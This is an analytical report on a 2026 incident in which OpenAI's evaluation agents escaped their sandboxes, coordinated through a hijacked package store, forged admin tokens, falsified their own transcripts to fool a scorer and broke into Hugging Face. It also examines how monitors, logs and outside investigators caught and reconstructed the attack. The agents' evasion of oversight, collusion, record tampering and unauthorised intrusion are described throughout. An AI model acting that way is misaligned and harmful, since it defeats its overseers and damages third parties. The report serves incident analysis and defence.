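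An effect that large would be important even if the true figure were somewhat smaller, because a prompt and a harness are easy to change. But neither passage gives the baseline rate, the number of runs or the name of the model. If the baseline were 50 per cent, a hundredfold drop would leave 5 compromises in every 1,000 runs, and it would take about 600 runs without a compromise to show that the rate was below that level. Both passages state that the rate "can" fall this far, so the figure may be the best of several. And because the harness and the prompt changed together, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

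OpenAI names messages from other agents as one cause of the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. Neither passage states whether the re-created tasks included such messages. If they didn't, the test shows how the harness affects an agent working alone, a milder situation than the one in July. METR could not test the effect of these messages on the model that did most of the damage because it had no access to that model, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

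Re-runs could also test OpenAI's explanation. In its records, agents were more likely to join the unauthorised message board when their tasks were harder and when they worked for longer. Hard tasks also tend to take longer, so the two effects can't easily be separated using the records alone. Researchers could separate them by giving agents impossible tasks with a short time limit and solvable tasks with a long one.

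In another test, OpenAI ran its auto-review system on stored transcripts from the incident. In this system, a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they go ahead. OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. This test is easier to arrange than a re-run because it doesn't need the original model. However, the transcripts only show what the agent did when nothing blocked it. After a block, the agent might have given up or tried something that the reviewer would miss. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged, so the result doesn't show how well the reviewer distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones.

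The report's boldest claim is that the system OpenAI now uses to monitor the models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running at the time. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the claim applies more to a repeat of July than to an unfamiliar incident. A page also helps only if staff act on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided not to stop the run. To address this, OpenAI has a new rule that teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

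Later outside testing is a reason to discount the claim somewhat. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2026 exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An agent that tries to avoid a monitor is a harder test than a stored transcript, though the exercise doesn't show that the monitor would have missed the July agents.

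### The access investigators need

METR published a proposal for outside investigations on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants to know whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes address the cause. Records of the incident can't settle the first question, because those other circumstances never arose.

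METR therefore wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need to interview staff and have complete transcripts or environments from which to reconstruct the incident. To find where the behaviour came from, they would use a language model to search the training data for similar incidents and count them. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining the model without parts of its training data to see how the result differs. For a large model, this would be far more expensive than re-running an agent.

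According to The Decoder, METR also sees a place for narrower investigations that establish the basic facts sooner, since a full one could take weeks or months. The proposal conflicts with a natural response to an incident, which is to shut off access to the model. A company could satisfy both aims by keeping the model in an isolated environment where investigators can run it under supervision, but this would keep a dangerous model usable.

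AI companies still give outside evaluators access voluntarily. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, and that both companies had promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic has said that its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training. But the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish, and the standards for access and reporting are unsettled. Singh and colleagues worked mainly with openly available models and published their environments, so anyone can repeat the runs. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the runs behind the harness result without the kind of access METR proposes.

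## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI staff had noticed them breaking their restrictions three times, and the company had rebuilt a server the agents had taken over. The incident is therefore a test of both logging and rebuilding. Most of what is known about events inside OpenAI comes from its own August report.

### Signals from May to July

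OpenAI's agents installed software from a shared package store that ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product. Many of the agents had no direct internet access, but the store was connected to the internet so that it could fetch packages. Many runs used the same login for the store.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed, but it left a file in the store. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the store asking other agents to upload a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, so the store became a message board for runs that were supposed to be separate. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information from the board.

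Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security response in early July did not know about the board or what it meant.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package store and created accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The on-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route through the network, but they advised that the run did not need to stop.

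OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so an attack that staff could trace to ExploitGym may have looked like part of the test. But the test did not require a message board or control of a shared server. Stopping would have wasted some computing time and delayed a result, so by the reasoning about stopping thresholds, even a modest chance of a real breach would have justified it.

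The third signal, which was harder to ignore, came late on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded the package store and it stopped working. Engineers restoring it the next day found an unauthorised administrator account, unfamiliar repositories, and added programs that could run commands on the server. By then, agents had had administrator control for nine days. A daily comparison of the server's administrators with an approved list would probably have exposed them on the first day.

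The logs were fairly good. OpenAI later used them to date the first file that an agent wrote to the store (07:59 UTC on 20 April) and the first message (17:06 on 12 May). By the end of June, two groups of staff had seen the message board, but neither had the authority, or perhaps the instructions, to start a company-wide response.

### The rebuild of 5 and 6 July

OpenAI followed much of the standard advice on 5 July. It took the package store offline, saved its storage before replacing it, and revoked the agents' credentials. The new server was online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. Around midday, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

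At 00:06 on 8 July, agents used the new server to open a public bug-tracking site. The rebuild had kept them off the internet for less than 47 hours, and for part of that time no cybersecurity evaluations were running. The agents had a new message board by 16:01 the same day.

| What had allowed the July outage | What OpenAI changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that turned an ordinary login into administrator access | Blocked the flawed feature and removed the shared login from new runs | Parts of the server that required no login |
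| A server that agents could use to reach the internet | Restricted the requests that agents could make | The server's internet connection, and a different flaw that gave agents use of it |
| A place where agents could leave notes | Replaced the server, which erased the notes | Another way to leave notes |
| A model trained while the board and the internet route existed | No reported change | The same model |
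| Tasks that no model had ever solved | No reported change | The same tasks |

The first row shows why removing the shared login had less effect than it might have. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), JFrog warned in the notes on its later security update that several flaws could be combined into a critical attack if anonymous access is switched on. That setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI's report describes several steps that agents took on the rebuilt server without logging in, so some form of anonymous access was evidently available. As OpenAI emphasises, the flaws were previously unknown, but the configuration seems to have made them easier to exploit.

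The server's position was a bigger problem than any one flaw. It was connected to both the agents and the internet, so any bug that let an agent influence the server's outgoing requests would reopen the route to the internet. OpenAI could have had a separate machine download approved packages and copy them to a store with no internet connection. Agents might still have taken over that store, but they would have needed another way to get online.

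The model had also changed since May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates the start of the "highly persistent" model's training to 11 June. By then, earlier agents' messages were already in the package store. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. The model had probably learned that looking for other agents' notes was worthwhile, and erasing the notes could not undo that. The equivalent of rebuilding the environment would have been to restore a version of the model from before this training.

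The tasks gave agents a reason to look for a way out. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up far more often than the others:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that at least one model had solved. When the evaluation resumed on 7 July, it included these tasks again.

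Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. That conclusion was reasonable for someone who knew only that intruders had used a particular flaw to take over a server, but much less so for someone who also knew about the notes in May, which showed that agents had been looking for ways around their restrictions for two months. OpenAI describes the loss of the message board as a side effect of the rebuild, which suggests that the responders were not trying to remove it.

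OpenAI could have corrected the mistake with a trial run, by restarting ExploitGym with the new package store cut off from the internet and watching what the agents did. The agents reached the internet within about a day of the actual restart and had a message board by that afternoon, so even a two-day trial would have had a good chance of revealing that they were still trying.

### From the package store to Hugging Face

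On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One of them tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package store, a permitted route around those controls that was not secure.

Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their tasks. They first took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. On 11 July, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's production machines. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker process to administrator access on several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By 13 July, they had run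 code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The message board also undermined the resets between runs. A credential on the board outlasted the container of the agent that posted it, so agents in later evaluations gained access they had done nothing to obtain.

OpenAI's next reported alert came on 19 July, 11 days after agents had regained internet access. The company already used a system to monitor its models' written reasoning in many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents. It did not use the system in these evaluations, which were among its most dangerous runs and also lacked the usual safeguards.

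### A replaced image and a leftover key

Starting on 9 July, an agent tampered with the container images in the package store's cache. It got the store to save the agent's own image under the name of a trusted one from CyberGym, a set of tasks related to ExploitGym. The agent did this so that the container it had been assigned to attack would load the image, which would give the agent control of the container and let it finish the task.

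Replacing a container that behaves oddly is an ordinary safety measure, but here it could have started the agent's image automatically. The specification for the new container would have identified the trusted image by name, and the store could have supplied the agent's image under that name. Including the trusted image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents, would normally have prevented this because the agent's image would have had a different digest. This protection requires the digest to come from somewhere the agent can't edit.

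OpenAI confirmed that the replacement succeeded but found no evidence that any container loaded the false image. This finding is more reassuring if it is based on download records from the container hosts rather than from the package store, because agents again had administrator access to the store from 13 July.

The second hazard involved a signing key. To prove it is an administrator, a program shows the package store a token, a short piece of text that the store has signed with a secret key. The store accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone with the key can make administrator tokens. Agents stole the key on 13 July and used it to forge one.

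They also left key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found these files and made a new administrator token. These agents ran on a different model from the one behind most of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies that model as another internal model from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming flagship.

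OpenAI had to replace the signing key to close this route, because doing so makes every token signed with the old key useless. It then had to search the cache for anything else the agents had left. Deleting every container from the 13 July runs would not have closed the route, nor would revoking the forged token, because the next agent could make another. A responder who checks only which credentials an intruder used will miss the ones the intruder can still create.

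### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's help. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through security records, raised the alarm after connecting several signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model was behind it. The disclosure also announced that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. The agents had spread over a weekend, when alerts may have been slower to reach people.

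Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, though the company's disclosure mentions only the compromised machines.

The victim of an attack usually has only its own logs, which start when the attacker arrives. While shutting this attack down, Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs, including the commands they had sent, from the Modal customer's application that the agents had used as a base. The company then matched these logs with its own server records, as its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) recounts in a detailed timeline dated 27 July. With both sets of records, investigators could check whether a command had arrived and what it had done.

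Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated version of the timeline, gives a total of 17,613 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up a base |
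| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing access and cleaning up |

A person who spent 30 seconds on each action would need about 147 hours to read them all. Hugging Face used language models instead and finished in hours, when it would have expected the work to take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the commands the agents had encrypted.

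Hugging Face recommends that other organisations choose and test such a model before they need one. This is good advice, but a language model can misread a command, so investigators should check any important step against the original record.

Some conclusions depended on how much detail each log entry contained. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud provider included a setting to simulate the command without carrying it out. A log that recorded the name of each command but not its settings would have made it look as if the agent had repeatedly tried to destroy things. Most of the 17,613 actions failed, so a log without results would also have exaggerated the damage.

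The reconstruction is incomplete because Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs, so the total is a minimum. Hugging Face's timeline attributes the attack to "the agent", but OpenAI's records show many agents in separate evaluations. Agents that shared a base would be hard to tell apart from outside. The companies' timelines also differ. The first action Hugging Face recorded came six hours before OpenAI says code first ran in the Modal customer's application. One possible reason is that Hugging Face also counted the agents' submissions to that application, which may have begun before any of them succeeded in running code.

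Outsiders can compare both accounts with a small independent record. The agents had stored some of their files in public Hugging Face repositories, and a threat-monitoring system happened to copy files from two of these repositories. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the system listed 544 files and retrieved 510, including the agents' own tools and the output of their commands. The files cover less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour attack, but they include the period when the agents were gaining access fastest.

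### The alert of 19 July and the link between the companies

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, its monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts connected to the package store.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
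|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage for them |
| 15:59 | Agents break out of the package store's container and control the machine underneath |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account on the package store |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

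The agents did some of their most serious damage to OpenAI's own systems in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop. Under OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, the agents would have been paused at about 12:35, which would probably have prevented everything in the middle three rows. The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used these credentials, but using them might have let an agent interfere with the records.

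The responders then traced the agents to an account at an outside file-hosting service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had found the account's credentials on the public internet and used the account to store tools and stolen data. OpenAI copied the files before removing them, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among them. It contacted Hugging Face so that the company could revoke the credentials.

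Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It also reported that its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. According to Willison, OpenAI realised it was looking at the same attack when it found that the credentials had already been cancelled.

The credentials alone would have been only suggestive, since two attackers can find the same leaked password. The hostname was stronger evidence because it belonged to OpenAI's internal server. The shared account connected both sets of stolen files, and together the three findings left little doubt that the thefts were linked. If OpenAI had deleted the files in the outside account to contain the attack, it would have lost the evidence that prompted the call.

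Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July did not name any hostnames or outside accounts. If the company already had these details and had published them, OpenAI could have searched its own records three days before its alert, and the link might have been made sooner. Publishing such details also tells an attacker what investigators know. Sending them privately to AI companies that run large numbers of agents would have avoided most of that risk.

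### Containment and the second rebuild

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They blocked ExploitGym from running and required all workloads in the research container system to run in small virtual machines, at first with no outbound network access. OpenAI cut off the package store, which it had put back into service within hours on 6 July, and then permanently removed it from the environment.

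The rebuild was also much wider. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began to rebuild the entire cluster, including its management system, database and storage. This time it also dealt with the model. By 23 July, staff had reported that every run using that family of models was shut down, and they had locked the weights, the files that contain a trained model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it.

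On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. The report of 23 July had therefore been wrong. Overlooking a running model for six days after an incident of this size suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of which models were running where. Without such a list, nobody can be sure that containment has finished.

The Hacker News reports that the agents used exposed credentials for four accounts at four outside services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. Rebuilding OpenAI's own environments could not undo this activity, so the company had to contact the owners.

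### OpenAI's remedial plan

OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, model training and incident response. The security changes do the most to correct the mistakes of the first rebuild. High-risk agents must run inside virtual machines and may not reach the internet, directly or through another service. The only exception is a controlled cache of web content, for workflows that need it. Separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster enforce these limits, so an agent that gets past the first must still get past the second. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still use.

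It intends to collect the same basic monitoring records across all its research systems, covering identities, network traffic and the systems that manage its machines. It is also adding more sensors to individual machines, along with tripwires and automatic tests of whether its controls still work. A tripwire could be a fake password that no legitimate program would use, so it should cause few false alarms. It should also work well for detecting agents like these, which collected every credential they could find. The automatic tests address the danger that a monitor stops working without anyone noticing.

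More sensors will help only if agents can't control them, and on 19 July the agents reached the sensors' credentials. In its report, OpenAI accepts that models may attack the controls themselves and calls for extra protection. One way to provide it would be to send the records immediately to a system outside the cluster.

OpenAI now also requires monitoring of written reasoning for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. The July evaluations were not monitored because no such requirement applied to them.

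The shutdown tools are meant to let responders halt every run of a certain type, agent or task across the company. OpenAI is also working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond. Eventually, OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for anyone. Such tools would have been useful in July, when shutting down all the runs of one model family took several days.

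The planned response times may still be too slow for some attacks. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to clear the alarm or pause the runs. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the message board 26 minutes after first getting Hugging Face's servers to reveal them. A monitor that first reacted to that step would have been too late to keep the credentials off the board. The plan therefore depends on catching agents earlier, while they are still probing their own environment. OpenAI's after-the-fact tests suggest that its monitor could do this.

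The new rules for incident response may matter most, because staff had seen the message board twice before July. The rules are to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Unauthorised coordination between agents is on the list, so the late-May observation would now require a response. The rule on restarts would cover the decision of 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the evaluations, apparently without asking anyone who knew about the board. Much of the plan was still under development in August, and OpenAI's report contains no measurements of how well the finished parts work.

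### Outside criticism

Some early criticism concerned OpenAI's motives for publishing. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written while OpenAI was still investigating, points out that a story about a model hacking another company also advertises the model's capabilities. It recommends treating the account as marketing until someone corroborates it. Hugging Face's timeline and the files described by SC Media have since corroborated the attack itself. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, but the account of what OpenAI staff saw and decided in May and June still comes from the company and is harder to check.

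The same article describes the techniques as mundane but the autonomy as new. Hugging Face reached a similar view. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes its conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Agents can try more routes, replace failed ones faster, and leave more evidence for people to interpret. These are reasons to rebuild quickly, but also to be suspicious of a quick rebuild, because an attacker that tries thousands of routes is likely to find one that a partial fix has left open.

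In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why the US authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. He also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

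A court would probably want to know what people at OpenAI knew and intended, and the agents' logs can't establish that. Records of staff decisions would be more important evidence, above all the record of the 27 June advice that the run could continue. OpenAI has published the outcome of that decision but not the reasoning behind it.

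## How investigators read the incident's records

The main outside account of the agents' behaviour comes from three researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI for six days and read the agents' transcripts, including the full written reasoning, and the messages the agents sent each other. METR's report explains how the researchers got these records, what was missing, and how much they had to trust AI systems to read them.

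### The terms and the visits

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The others resembled questions in METR's proposal for outside investigations.

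The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the company's response. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

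METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased the rest. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the report.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They requested data and interviewed nine of the company's researchers. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

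| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | about 80, then about 200 more | about 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Too little time with the larger datasets |
| 5 and 6 August | about 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered a minority of the attack |
| 15 and 16 August | about 1,300 | 1.2 million | Small gaps in many transcripts |

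### The message board and the transcripts

The 1.2 million entries came from one part of the package store's cache, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. Most were fragments of files, because each entry could hold only a short text, so agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. It believes a few thousand more messages are among the entries it could not classify, which brings the total to over 70,000. It decoded 4,489 of the files but opened far fewer.

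About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The same part of the cache held another 18.8 million entries that did not follow the agents' message format. METR and an OpenAI researcher found no deliberate communication in them. METR estimates from a random sample that over 90 per cent came from agents trying to cheat on security tasks and less than 5 per cent from ordinary use of the cache. Anyone who had looked at the cache in July would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

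OpenAI estimates that the copied part of the cache holds at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication that went through the package store. METR found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also communicated through other channels, including an outside service and Hugging Face datasets.

The messages were heavily abbreviated and hard to understand without the transcripts. METR at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, meant a stage in a shared project. The larger set of transcripts showed that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

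The transcripts also helped investigators establish who wrote each message, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another, and agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. For nearly all the other messages, the best proof of authorship was the transcript record of an agent posting them.

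### Whether transcripts were missing

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like this can miss agents that contributed in ways nobody has thought to search for.

To measure the gap, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and METR traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, it put the coverage at roughly 30 per cent.

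For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the message board. This produced 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which were not in the earlier set. METR repeated its test with 100 messages from the same week.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that posted the message | 93 |
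| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

(A more detailed table in the report adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.)

METR concludes that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. If the true figure were exactly 95 per cent, a sample of 100 messages would include at most one from a missing agent only about 4 per cent of the time. The sample therefore supports a figure above 95 per cent, though "well over" is a little too strong. METR also estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of this size, the uncertainty range for that estimate is roughly 86 to 97 per cent.

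The test works because the package store and the harness kept separate records. Both datasets came from OpenAI, but if the company had left an agent out of the transcripts, that agent's messages would have matched no transcript. The test could still miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because it would have posted no messages to trace.

After the second visit, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. A larger dataset of 1,300 transcripts let it match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so reconstruct projects involving hundreds of agents. One agent had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. METR also discovered that agents had altered some of the transcripts, which it had missed on both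 earlier visits.

### Estimating when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for the actions in between. OpenAI told METR that it did not have enough time or computing power to recover the missing times. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example in a web server's reply, and used those to estimate the others.

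Suppose an agent sees that it is 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100. Step 60 is a third of the way between the two, so the estimate is

10:00 + 30 minutes × (60 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 10:10

This assumes that every step took the same time. If step 41 was a 25-minute download, the agent really reached step 60 at nearly 10:27.

METR tested the method by hiding known times one by one and estimating them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Most of these tests were easy because the known times tend to be close together. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions. METR had estimated ten of them this way, and those estimates were within a few minutes.

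Investigators had to estimate times because the transcripts didn't include the time of each tool call. Errors of a few minutes hardly matter for showing how the attack grew over several days, but they can put two agents' discoveries in the wrong order. METR found three agents that apparently made a discovery before the agent that made it widely known, and lists inaccurate times as one possible explanation.

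### Gaps left by container resets

The agents' containers sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state. A reset also returned the agent's memory to that state and deleted everything after that point from its transcript. Messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board, because the board was outside the container.

Two of the 100 messages in the final test came from such a lost period, both from the same agent. The agent later noted in its reasoning that it saw messages it had written but did not remember sending. Without the board, neither the agent nor the investigators would have had any sign of that activity.

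METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. It first calculated 7.5 per cent, and OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change, so outsiders cannot check the lower figure. Some agents tried to cause a reset, hoping it would erase incriminating steps. METR found no evidence that any succeeded by 13 July, but acknowledges that a successful attempt might have erased its own traces. A log that resets did not roll back would have avoided both problems.

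Other transcripts seem to end too early. In one case, a program launched by an agent posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, and by then all 11 agents identified as the attack's main coordinators were no longer active. METR suspects that something outside the agents shut them down, but does not know what. The system that starts and stops OpenAI's jobs may well have recorded the reason, which the agents' transcripts would not contain.

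### Records that agents could alter

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts (at least 96), agents interfered with the record so that some tool calls or their results did not match what actually ran. The cases that METR noticed were small tests and easy to spot. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, but OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check.

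The true share is probably higher, because the search missed at least one case METR already knew about. METR found no large-scale falsification and thinks it would have seen some intermediate cases if agents had reached that scale. This is reasonable, but it cannot rule out falsification good enough to leave no trace.

A harness relies on other components to report the results of commands. If an agent can control one of those components, it can make the harness record a false result. A hash chain won't reveal this because it only detects changes made after an entry is written, but a log kept outside the agent's reach could. In July, the agents' written reasoning helped expose them because they commented on their tests as they ran them. METR looked for signs that agents had also manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, but future agents may be less open about what they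 are doing.

OpenAI's report also describes models trying to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs. According to the report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to contradict METR, which found altered results in transcripts from OpenAI.

Both accounts can be true if the graders and monitors used different records from the transcripts METR received. For the July evaluations, OpenAI's claim may be true but uninformative, because the grader did not read transcripts and the company's monitor of written reasoning was not running. OpenAI may also have meant only attempts to rewrite earlier entries, and METR found no successful attempts of that kind either. But if the monitors read the same transcripts as METR, OpenAI's statement is wrong. OpenAI does not say which logs it means. Someone with access to the monitors'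 logs could settle the question by looking up one of the altered tool calls.

Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, which was a week after they had regained administrator access to the package store. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed, and it considers major changes unlikely because agents had little reason to make them. But METR had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents took over the machine that ran the store and could have changed the board more easily.

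### What the agents' reasoning shows

The transcripts record the reasons agents gave for joining the attack. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping other agents. Most agents had several reasons. The analyst judged that the main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30.

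METR therefore concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's report describes them as trying to find or steal the solutions. The difference matters for prevention, because keeping solutions offline will not discourage an agent that wants to study the scorer. But the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since nearly all the agents expressed both interests. METR also had no time to check the analyst's classifications in detail.

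Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what the others did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

### AI systems as analysts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A transcript of one million tokens contains about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take

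1,300 × 50 = 65,000 hours

or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with one agent managing a group of others. The work used about $400,000 in free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI eventually let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. Safety filters interfered with the work at first, as they had at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had to turn them off for the investigators.

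METR ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one type of behaviour. The model went through every transcript in sections, listed the entries that showed the behaviour, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, and wrote up the results. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack comes from one of these searches. Altogether, the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of those pages.

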